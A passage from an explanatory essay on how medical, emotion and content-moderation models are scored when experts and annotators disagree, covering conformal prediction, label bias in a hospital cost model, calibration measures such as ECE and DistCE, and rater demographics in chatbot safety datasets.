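A model can give a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how many to include. The developer picks a target, such as 73%, and uses past cases to find a cut-off score that about 73% of the correct labels would pass. For a new patient, the set contains every condition that the model scores above the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the correct label at least 73% of the time, however accurate the model is.

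In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) tested this guarantee on 1,949 skin cases. They calibrated the sets to contain the voted label 73% of the time, but on average the sets covered only 62% of the dermatologists' combined plausibility. For the growth described above, a set with haemangioma alone would contain the voted label but cover only 33% of the plausibility, and it would leave out melanoma, the most dangerous condition to miss.

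Their remedy is to draw several labels for each past case in proportion to the plausibilities. For this growth, about a third of the draws would be haemangioma and about a quarter melanoma. With ten draws per case, the sets reached the 73% target on average, but they grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Longer sets are harder for doctors to use, but the shorter ones had met their target only because the vote discarded the other opinions.

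The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the result. With several draws per case, the basic method guarantees only 46% coverage for a 73% target, though a variant that sets aside more data guarantees nearly the full target. Both guarantees concern what dermatologists would say, so the 27% plausibility of melanoma doesn't mean that 27% of such growths are melanomas.

### The cost of care as a label for illness

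In dermatology, the label is at least an opinion about the patient's illness, but the hospital model that Jacobs and Wallach criticised predicted what each patient's care would cost the next year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the scores, bills and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments.

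Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' costs and health, and found that the model did well on costs but failed on health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were.

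To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models with the same method and the same kinds of information, excluding race, but gave each model a different label. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
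| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. That group's share of costs fell by 4.4 percentage points, and its share of illness rose by 4.3. Tuning the cost model could not have achieved this, because a more accurate cost forecast would reproduce the difference in spending more exactly.

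Doctors didn't correct much of the problem either. They received information about patients above a lower cut-off and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have made it 26.9%.

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced cost with an index of predicted health and cost, keeping the same patients, predictors and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

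Counting chronic conditions is an improvement, but the count comes from recorded diagnoses, so it may still understate Black patients' needs if they have less access to care. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but hospitals have these results only for the patients they test. The programme aims to help the patients who would benefit most, and they may not always be the sickest.

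### Patients' pain or radiologists' grades

A medical judgement can leave out something important, even when it seems an obvious improvement on billing records, which rank low in the table. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by the damage they can see on an X-ray. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients whose knees have the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

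Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays alone. The data covered 4,172 people and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one time. Black patients were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall, and their average pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale.

Radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, leaving about 9.6 points unexplained, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%, leaving about 6. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to have a cause that is visible in the knee but missing from the standard grade. A model trained on the grades could not have revealed this, because even a perfect copy of the radiologists' grading would have explained the same 9%.

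One objection is that the model might have learned to recognise Black patients instead of painful knees. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that AI can identify a patient's race from several kinds of medical image. A model that used race as a shortcut would predict more pain for Black patients and so appear to explain the racial gap in pain. The result is convincing only to the extent that the predictions also tell more painful knees from less painful ones among patients of the same race.

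The choice of label could affect treatment, because surgeons consider the severity of arthritis when they decide whether to replace a knee. Among Black patients in severe pain, using the model's score instead of the radiologist's grade would roughly double the proportion of knees that qualify for surgery. Finding out whether those patients would be better off after surgery would take a trial or long follow-up.

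### Cancers that would never cause harm

Some labels are misleading even when every expert agrees. Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive because a pathologist who re-examines the tissue will still see cancer. In South Korea, screening for thyroid cancer became common in the 2000s. By 2011, doctors were diagnosing the disease at about 15 times the 1993 rate, while deaths from it had hardly changed. Most of the additional cancers were probably harmless.

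The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and the physician Gilbert Welch argued in 2019 that relying on pathologists' labels as ground truth is a basic problem for AI that learns to detect cancer. Pathologists judge how cells look at one moment, but the patient needs to know what the cells will do. Even a model that matches pathologists perfectly could worsen overdiagnosis by finding more small cancers.

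Suppose a model gives 100 growths a cancer score of 0.9, and pathologists call 90 of them cancer. The score is calibrated to the pathologists' diagnoses. But if 30 of those cancers would never have caused harm, a growth with this score has a 60% chance of being a dangerous cancer. A patient who learns only that the model is calibrated may agree to surgery she would have declined had she known this.

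Adamson and Welch suggested having several pathologists label each case and training algorithms to recognise a middle category for cases on which the pathologists disagree. This would warn patients about borderline cases. It would do less to prevent overdiagnosis, because pathologists can unanimously diagnose a cancer that would never have spread.

Later events don't fully solve the problem, because doctors treat most cancers they find. If a patient has surgery and lives another 30 years, either the surgery saved her or she was never in danger. Trials can help by comparing groups. A British trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with prostate cancer to surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. After 15 years, only about 2 to 3% of each group had died of the disease, though most of the monitored men had eventually had treatment. A doctor can learn from such a trial how much a diagnosis usually matters,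 but not whether a particular man's cancer is harmful.

### Five AI tools at one hospital

Hospitals may discover these problems only when they try a product. In a 2021 study, Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a major American hospital evaluate five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts. When the hospital tried the tools in practice and compared their results with its own experts' work, none met expectations.

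When the managers looked at where the labels came from, they found that the experts behind them had often been uncertain. In Högberg and colleagues' summary, the main finding was that the ground truth contained the "know-what" of clinical practice but not the "know-how". For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a shadow can look at last year's scan, read the patient's history or ask a colleague. If the label comes from a doctor who saw only one image, a model can match it without being much use to a radiologist who has all that information.

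Five tools at one hospital are too few to show how common this is, but the managers' experience suggests a practical way to calibrate trust before buying a product. They asked who had made the labels and with what information, then tested the tools against the work their own doctors do, and found that relying on reported accuracy alone had led them to expect too much.

### Doctors as graders of language models

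Language models that answer health questions are even harder to score, because an answer can be accurate, incomplete and badly worded at once. Developers therefore ask doctors to grade the answers. HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors. A typical criterion might require the reply to tell someone with chest pain to seek emergency care.

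A language model, GPT-4.1, does the routine grading. To check it, OpenAI compared its judgments of whether replies met certain criteria with physicians' judgments, and compared the physicians' judgments with one another. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than the average physician did in five of the seven areas tested. That supports using the model as a grader, but it also means the physicians often disagreed. A grader can beat the average physician on such a test by predicting the most common opinion, without knowing more medicine.

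MedHELM, another medical benchmark from 2025, reports a correlation of 0.43 between clinicians' ratings of the same answers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A panel of language models reached 0.47 with the clinicians. One can estimate how reliable an average of *k* clinicians would be from the correlation *r* between two of them:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.43, the average of three clinicians' ratings has a reliability of 0.69, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.79. Paying for five opinions is worthwhile if the clinicians differ because of slips or tiredness. If they differ about how cautious a reply should be, the average is stable but may represent a view that none of them holds. A small difference between two models' scores may then reflect which clinicians did the grading.

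Scoring a model against doctors' judgments also penalises it for detecting something they all missed. The knee study avoided this by scoring the model against what patients felt.

### When a better reference standard is enough

Better labels can solve many of these problems when the patient either has the condition or doesn't, a more accurate test exists, and doctors can give it to a random sample of patients regardless of the model's output. For example, a CT scan can reveal fractures that an X-ray misses. When every available test is imperfect, methods like Hui and Walter's can sometimes estimate the tests' error rates.

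The dermatologists' disagreement is partly of this kind. Their uncertainty was inherent in the photograph, but the growth itself had a definite diagnosis, which a biopsy could probably have revealed. Biopsies of similar growths would show how confident a model should be, though it still couldn't make a certain diagnosis from an unclear picture. If 20 of 100 growths that look like this one turn out to be melanomas, the model should give melanoma a 20% chance, even if the dermatologists' plausibility was 27%. But doctors can't justify a biopsy for everyone with a harmless-looking spot, so this evidence will be scarcest where the disease seems least likely.

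Better tests help less when people disagree about what to measure. With a sharper microscope, pathologists will find more cancers, but it won't show them which ones to treat. A surgeon deciding whether to replace a knee may care about visible damage, pain or the likely benefit of the operation. She needs to know which of these a model learned to predict before she can use its accuracy to judge how far to trust it.

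## When annotators disagree, what should a model's confidence match?

GoEmotions is a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon asked people to tag with emotions. One comment reads, "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, lists the five annotators' answers: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; approval and desire. The consensus version of the dataset keeps an emotion only if at least two annotators chose it, so the comment is labelled "approval", even though three of the five did not choose it.

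Three to five people labelled each comment in this dataset, and they fully agreed on only 13.6% of the comments, according to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

A model that labels the September comment "approval" should be 100% confident if the aim is to match the consensus label, but 40% confident if the aim is to match the share of annotators who would agree. The dataset doesn't record what the writer felt, so nobody can check the model against that.

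Scoring against the consensus can also make a model look better than people. One model trained on GoEmotions predicted the consensus labels better than 87% of the annotators did. But the annotators were giving their own opinions, not trying to predict the label a rule would produce from everyone's answers. Kucharski concludes that the model had at best learned that rule.

### A perfect model that fails the test

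In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that the usual test of calibration does not work when annotators disagree. Their examples come from natural language inference, a task in which people read a description and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. One item describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Of 100 people, 35 called the statement correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

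The item is in ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgements for each of about 4,600 items. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a model that reproduces the annotator distribution (the share of annotators who would give each label) exactly for every item. It represents people's judgements perfectly, so a sound test should call it calibrated.
2. The model's top answer is always the most popular one. Scored against the voted label, it is right every time.
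3. Its confidence is the share of votes for that answer, which is 35% for the woman at the loom.
4. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then the gap between 100% accuracy and the model's average confidence. The more people disagree, the worse the perfect model scores.

On the part of ChaosNLI that Baan and colleagues tested, the perfect model, whose confidence matches the annotators' votes, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, because the most popular answer got 75% of the votes on average. RoBERTa, an older language model that was right 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14. The perfect model could get a lower ECE only if its confidence exceeded the annotators' own certainty. The gap would be smaller on most datasets, because ChaosNLI contains only items that had already divided five earlier annotators, but the argument doesn't depend on its size.

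Their main alternative, DistCE, compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' answers item by item. If $f_c(x)$ is the model's probability for label *c* on item *x*, and $\pi_c(x)$ is the share of annotators who chose that label, then

$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\bigl|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\bigr|.$$

Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, and the model assigns those labels 90%, 5% and 5%. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.30. A model that matches the human split exactly has an error of zero. RoBERTa's average error was 0.26.

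ECE and DistCE also differ on how much temperature scaling helps. This common way to recalibrate a trained model divides its raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. Scaling lowers the model's confidence if *T* is above 1 and raises it if *T* is below 1, without changing its top answer. With the best choice of *T*, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, while its average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the annotators closely on fewer items. Predictions based on 20 random votes per item came far closer to the full 100 votes than RoBERTa's predictions did, with or without scaling.

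### How voted labels push confidence the wrong way

Developers usually choose *T* by fitting it to voted labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show why this leaves models overconfident. If 100 comments each split annotators 70 to 30, and a model gives the popular label a confidence of 0.8 each time, the voted label is always the popular one. The model therefore looks underconfident, and fitting lowers *T*. But only 70% of annotators would agree with the model, so *T* should go up.

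Tao and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data with three clusters of points. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would give one label and 30% another. They used voted labels both to train a small network and to choose *T*. Measured against the voted labels, the network's ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11%.

They also measured the error against randomly drawn labels. They drew one label for each point in proportion to the annotators' answers, computed the ECE, and averaged it over 100 draws. They call the drawn label the "true label", but "sampled label" is a better name, because a randomly chosen annotator can be wrong. Against sampled labels, the same adjustment raised the error from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard methods gave almost identical results.

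On real data, temperature scaling with voted labels usually helps. Most of the models were initially so overconfident that even fitting to the votes raised *T*, though not enough. The table shows ECE against sampled labels for a set of small photographs with about 51 annotators each and for ChaosNLI.

| Adjustment | Photographs | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature, fitted to voted labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
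| Temperature, fitted to softened votes | 1.57% | 4.16% |
| Temperature, fitted to one random annotator per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Temperature, fitted to all annotators | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| More flexible method, fitted to voted labels | 4.46% | 11.55% |
| More flexible method, fitted to all annotators | 1.25% | 2.57% |

With voted labels, the more flexible method did slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the problem is the labels, not the method. Stutz and colleagues had found the same problem in medical prediction sets.

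Fitting *T* to one randomly chosen annotator's label per item worked about as well as using every annotator's label, because *T* depends on averages over thousands of items. If 100 comments each split people 70 to 30, about 30 of the randomly chosen labels will give the minority answer, while none of the majority-vote labels will. A company that keeps its annotators' individual answers can therefore fix this problem without buying more labels.

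The "softened votes" method in the table doesn't need individual annotators' answers. If the model's average confidence in the voted label is 80%, the method takes 20% from each voted label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. This assumes that the model is unsure roughly as often as people disagree. The assumption failed for one skin disease model tested with simulated dermatologists. Softened votes reduced its error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while fitting *T* to the simulated dermatologists' answers reduced it to 7.1%.

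### Is expected calibration error still worth reporting?

Tao and colleagues' main measure is a form of ECE, which Baan and colleagues say doesn't apply when people inherently disagree. But if ECE is computed against labels sampled from the annotators, the perfect model scores zero given enough data, because when its confidence is 70%, a random annotator agrees with it 70% of the time. The proof that ECE fails is therefore an objection to using majority-vote labels, not to the rest of the calculation, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

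A simulation in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) supports this reading. When labels were made by rounding each probability to yes or no, a model with exactly the right probabilities had an ECE of about 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. If the labels are random draws from those probabilities, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

Baan and colleagues make a stronger case for a measure that works on individual items. A model could give a confidence of 0.7 to two equally large groups of comments, one that splits annotators 90 to 10 and another that splits them 50 to 50. Sampled labels would match the model's predictions 70% of the time, so its ECE would be zero. Yet its confidence would be off by 20 percentage points on every comment, which DistCE would reveal. Tao and colleagues partly meet this objection by also reporting scores that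 compare the model's distribution with the annotators' on each item.

But DistCE needs many votes per item. If a comment would split the whole population 60 to 40, the split among 100 random annotators will differ from that by about 4 points on average, and the split among five will differ by about 17. So with five annotators, even a model that predicts the 60-40 split exactly would have an average DistCE of 0.17, not much better than RoBERTa's score against 100 annotators. For a dataset with only a few labels per item, ECE against sampled labels is more informative, though it guarantees nothing about any one comment.

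A user can't tell from either measure what an even split in a model's output means. People might divide evenly over the comment, or the model might be unable to interpret it. A colleague's second opinion will probably help a moderator in the second case, but in the first she will only learn which side the colleague is on. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that one set of probabilities can't express both kinds of uncertainty. They propose using the model's probabilities to represent how annotators' judgments vary, and other tools, such as a separate module trained to predict errors, to indicate when the model is likely to be wrong.

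### Can a model tell which comments will divide people?

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,553 Instagram comments that annotators had graded as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five annotators chose the same grade for only 4.1% of them. The researchers used the Brier score, which is based on squared differences, to measure how far a model's probabilities were from the annotators' answers. A model trained on majority labels scored 0.294. Even a model that knew how the whole pool of annotators would split would score about 0.069 rather than zero, because five votes are a small sample.

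Temperature scaling with majority labels lowered the score to 0.182, achieving half of the possible improvement. A slightly more flexible adjustment, fitted to the annotator distributions, lowered it to 0.144, and adding training on those distributions lowered it to 0.137. As in Tao and colleagues' real datasets, the model was so overconfident at first that majority labels were enough to correct much of the problem.

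The adjusted model was much better on average, but its confidence was still almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about a given comment (a correlation of about 0.14). When Bisharat and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to pick out disputed comments, it scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The models matched the annotators worst on unanimous comments, because a model that has learned to predict disagreement rarely gives any label full confidence.

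Other studies support this. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings. No correlation was stronger than 0.14, and the only statistically significant ones showed higher confidence where people disagreed more. On GoEmotions, Inoshita and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 between the uncertainty of four fairly small language models and that of the annotators. An older model trained on the dataset reached 0.47. The language models came closest to people on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude. Approval, the label of the September comment, was among the emotions where they differed most from people.

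If a model's own confidence is a poor guide, a second model might do better. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict the distribution of annotators' labels. Their system declines to answer when the main model's probabilities are too far from that prediction, and the best versions also account for the main model's uncertainty. On a ChaosNLI test of just 312 items, with the cut-off set to keep accuracy at 90%, the system answered 36% of the items, compared with 8% when the decision was based on the main model's own confidence.

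On hate speech comments like those it had trained on, the system did no better than the main model's confidence. It did better on three unfamiliar datasets, but for each of these Khurana and colleagues report results from the group of annotators that worked best. A platform that has to choose its annotators in advance should expect a smaller improvement.

Bisharat and colleagues tested the idea under ideal conditions, using the actual amount of disagreement about each comment to decide which ones to send to human moderators. When moderators took 30% of the comments, the model was right about 77.2% of the rest, compared with 77.0% when comments were chosen by the model's confidence alone. When moderators took 50%, the advantage grew to three percentage points, but some of that doesn't reflect better decisions about which comments need a human. A comment with a 3–2 vote might have had a different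 majority label if five other people had voted, so removing such comments leaves ones whose labels the model is more likely to match. The same effect may account for part of the gain on ChaosNLI.

### Is a 70% vote share a 70% chance of being right?

A model's confidence should match the distribution of annotators' labels when someone wants to know what people would say, but that distribution can be badly misleading when there is a fact to find out.

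Say that ten people look at a blurred photograph, and seven say it shows a wolf while three say it shows a dog. If wolves and dogs are equally common in the collection, and each person is independently right 70% of the time, then the odds that it is a wolf are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 97%. If each person is right only 55% of the time, the same votes give odds of about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. With 1,000 people who are each right 70% of the time, the correct animal gets about 70% of the votes on almost every photograph, so a 70% share means near certainty.

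In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) prove that as the number of annotators grows, vote shares become calibrated to the truth only if the annotators are hardly ever wrong. In 39 datasets with reference answers, vote shares were underconfident, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.0%. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each annotator's error rates, was overconfident, with an average ECE of 13.6%.

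Shared mistakes, which the method can't detect, are a likely reason for that overconfidence. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if the correlation between voters is just 0.1, a thousand votes are worth no more than about ten independent ones. Temperature scaling with some of the reference answers reduced the method's error to 5.9%, but it can be used only when somebody has established the truth for part of the data.

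Annotators can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Suppose seven of ten call a comment toxic. If the other three missed a slur in the last line, the comment is toxic under the rules, and a model should be close to certain. If the comment repeats an insult without making clear whether the writer agrees with it, the item is indeterminate, meaning that more than one label is reasonable under the instructions. The 70% then describes how people read the comment when they lack the context. If the ten differ over what counts as toxic, as with the joke about religion, there is no hidden correct answer, so the 70% can't be the probability of one.

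The votes look the same in all three cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical framework to help decide when a consensus label is appropriate. It separates disagreement by source, including the item, the annotator and the particular trial. A simpler check is to ask the annotators again. People who slipped will usually correct themselves on a second reading, and people who lacked context may change their minds when they see the whole conversation. Disagreement that remains after both steps is probably about values. Bisharat and colleagues' annotators had already seen the preceding comments and a list of graded examples, so vague instructions are an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. Some of it could still be due to carelessness, because the researchers chose not to filter out unreliable workers.

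### How many annotators are enough?

Most language datasets have only three to five labels per item, according to Khurana and colleagues. If 70% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, five chosen at random will all agree about one time in six, and a majority of them will call it harmless about as often. Five labels are therefore weak evidence of how people in general would judge that comment.

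Recalibration needs far fewer labels per item, because the errors average out over the dataset. Bisharat and colleagues fitted their adjustment once with a single label per comment and once with all five, and the Brier score was 0.146 both times. Testing a model on individual items requires many more labels for each one, so it makes sense to buy single labels for most of the data and perhaps 100 labels per item for a small test set. Khurana and colleagues worked around the shortage of labels for hate speech in another way. They chose 24 annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 comments, trained a small model to imitate each one, and combined these models to estimate the annotator distribution.

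Even 100 votes can hide whether an even split comes from a single divided population or from two groups that each agree among themselves. In an irony dataset that Bisharat and colleagues also analysed, men and women called about the same share of items ironic (32% and 30%), but their majority answers differed on 26% of the items. On those items, a model calibrated to everyone's votes together may describe neither group well. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people won't help, so somebody has to decide whose answers the model's confidence should match.

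## Whose judgement should decide the right answer in content moderation?

A platform has to either keep a comment or remove it, even when its moderators disagree. A model's score can help with that decision only if people know what it predicts. A score of 0.8 might mean that moderators will probably remove the comment, that the comment probably breaks the platform's written rule, or that it should probably be removed whatever the rule says. Even people who agree with Guerdan and colleagues that annotators' verdicts are only a proxy can disagree about what those verdicts stand in for.

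### One comment and three targets

Suppose a mayor cuts bus services, and someone comments on the news story, "Somebody should throw this clown under one of his own buses." The platform's rule tells moderators to remove calls for violence but allow obvious exaggeration. A model gives a score of 0.8 to this comment and to each of 99 other angry jokes about public figures.

The moderators, who have a few seconds for each comment, remove 80 of the 100, including the bus comment. Senior staff then review all 100, consulting the rule and the full thread. They conclude that only 30 break the rule, and that the bus comment doesn't because no reasonable reader would take it as a plan. The score of 80% is therefore perfectly calibrated to the moderators' decisions, but 50 percentage points too high as an estimate of how many comments break the rule.

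The rule itself may also be too strict or too lax. A councillor who gets death threats might want 90 of the comments removed because she thinks such jokes make violence seem normal, while a free speech campaigner might remove five.

| Target | Removals per 100 comments scored 0.8 | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| What moderators will decide | 80 | A manager planning next month's workload |
| What the rule requires | 30 | A moderator deciding a case, or a user wondering whether to appeal |
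| What ought to come down | 5 to 90, depending on who answers | The people who write the rule |

A moderator's job is to apply the rule. If she trusts the 0.8, she will remove the bus comment and repeat her colleagues' mistake. The platform won't find the problem in its records, because the score will match moderators' decisions more closely as they follow it more often.

For some comments, all three targets give the same answer, as when someone posts a woman's home address and urges people to attack her. When people disagree about how to read a rule, for example over what counts as obvious exaggeration, they can often settle it by pointing to the wording or to earlier decisions. But the wording and earlier decisions won't settle which comments ought to come down. Evidence on whether such jokes lead to attacks would help, but the councillor and the campaigner could agree on the evidence and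 still weigh safety against free speech differently.

How a platform collects labels affects what they are suited for. Bisharat and colleagues describe a distinction between prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply a rubric, and descriptive labelling, in which they give their own opinions. A model that enforces a rule needs prescriptive labels. Descriptive labels are more useful to the people who write the rule, but then it matters whose opinions the platform has collected.

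### How annotators' beliefs affect their labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English, a dialect that people and models often mistake for toxic language. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a set that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

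The table shows correlations between annotators' views and their ratings. A dash means that the study found no significant link.

| Annotator's views | Anti-Black posts rated as racist | African American English posts rated as racist | Swearing rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
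| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. The study gives strong evidence that beliefs affect labels for anti-Black posts, but much weaker evidence that they explain why posts in African American English are wrongly flagged.

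Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly on the dialect posts. A platform that recruits a racially balanced team may still get labels that depend heavily on which members of each group it hired.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators' racist beliefs were linked to their ratings of anti-Black posts in the same direction as in the first study. Conservative annotators were this time clearly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, but some of these posts also contained slurs or swearing, which may partly explain this. Both studies asked for people's own reactions, so they don't show how much trained moderators would differ when applying a rule.

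Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from the others. The difference was just short of statistically significant. It might also arise because people who rate nearly every such post as racist give ratings that vary little, which tends to lower their correlation with any score.

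### Who rates a chatbot's reply as unsafe?

Comparing groups of raters requires many ratings per item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans of different races and ages to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After they removed 19 people for careless work, each conversation had 104 ratings. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias and other problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as rating the conversation unsafe.

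In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) discuss one of these conversations. The user proposes to look for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters.

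The groups were small, with 23 Black and 25 white raters, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but it shows how a label can depend on who is recruited. In a pool of only Black and white raters voting in these proportions, the majority would call the reply unsafe only if at least about two fifths were Black.

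Balancing a pool of raters by race and gender separately may not be enough. Homan and colleagues analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India, and found that race and gender had effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A panel with the right number of women and the right number of Asian raters could still mislead if nearly all its Asian raters were men. Some groups were too small for firm conclusions, including Indigenous raters, of whom there were only ten.

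The largest disagreement that Aroyo and colleagues report is between the raters and the company's safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A model that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would therefore be only 66% accurate against the majority vote. Experts and raters would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose provocative ones and aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe labels.

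### Scoring a model against each person's settled opinion

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to remove annotators' careless slips but keep the sincere dissent that a majority vote discards. They score a model against each annotator's primary label, the one she would give most often if she could judge the same comment many times without remembering her earlier answers. For yes-or-no labels the method works as follows:

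1. Find comments that the same person labelled twice, and measure how often people contradicted themselves. Call this rate *r*.
2. Work out the chance *q* that a single label differs from the person's primary label. People contradict themselves when exactly one of their two labels is a slip, so *r* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
3. Use *q* to correct the share of annotators *v* who called a comment toxic:

$$v^* = \frac{v - q}{1 - 2q}$$

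4. Draw labels in the corrected proportions and score the model against them.

On comments that 55 to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes *q* about 0.176. If six of ten annotators call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. The correction is the same as for random label errors, except that it uses each person's settled opinion in place of the true label.

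Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 1.8 million online comments. They imagined a model that always predicts the majority label, which would get a perfect score in an ordinary test. Its recall would be only 0.49 when measured against people's settled opinions, meaning that when someone's settled opinion was that a comment was toxic, the majority agreed about half the time.

They also report ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one. A real model's AUC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against settled opinions, and the imagined model also scored 0.73. They describe the imagined model's scores as the highest any classifier could reach, but for AUC that is true only of models that answer yes or no. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would score higher, although the platform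 would still have to choose a cutoff.

The same method hardly changed the results for tasks with clearer answers. A model that always gave the majority answer had a corrected accuracy of 99.7% on choosing the meaning of a word and 91.1% on naming objects in small photographs. This suggests that the low figures for toxicity come mainly from disagreement about toxicity rather than the method. But the figures also depend on how *q* is estimated. When the researchers estimated it from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, the imagined model's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.81.

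An annotator who consistently misreads a friendly dialect word as an insult will never contradict herself, so the method will treat her error as a sincere view. The method also gives every annotator equal weight, so the result still depends on whom the platform recruited.

### Choosing a jury

The split in annotators' votes shows how many of them disagree, but not who they are. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model trained to predict the split matched both men's and women's judgements of irony better than a model trained on majority labels. The gap between the two groups stayed the same, because a single model gives one prediction per comment and can't match men's judgements on some comments and women's on others.

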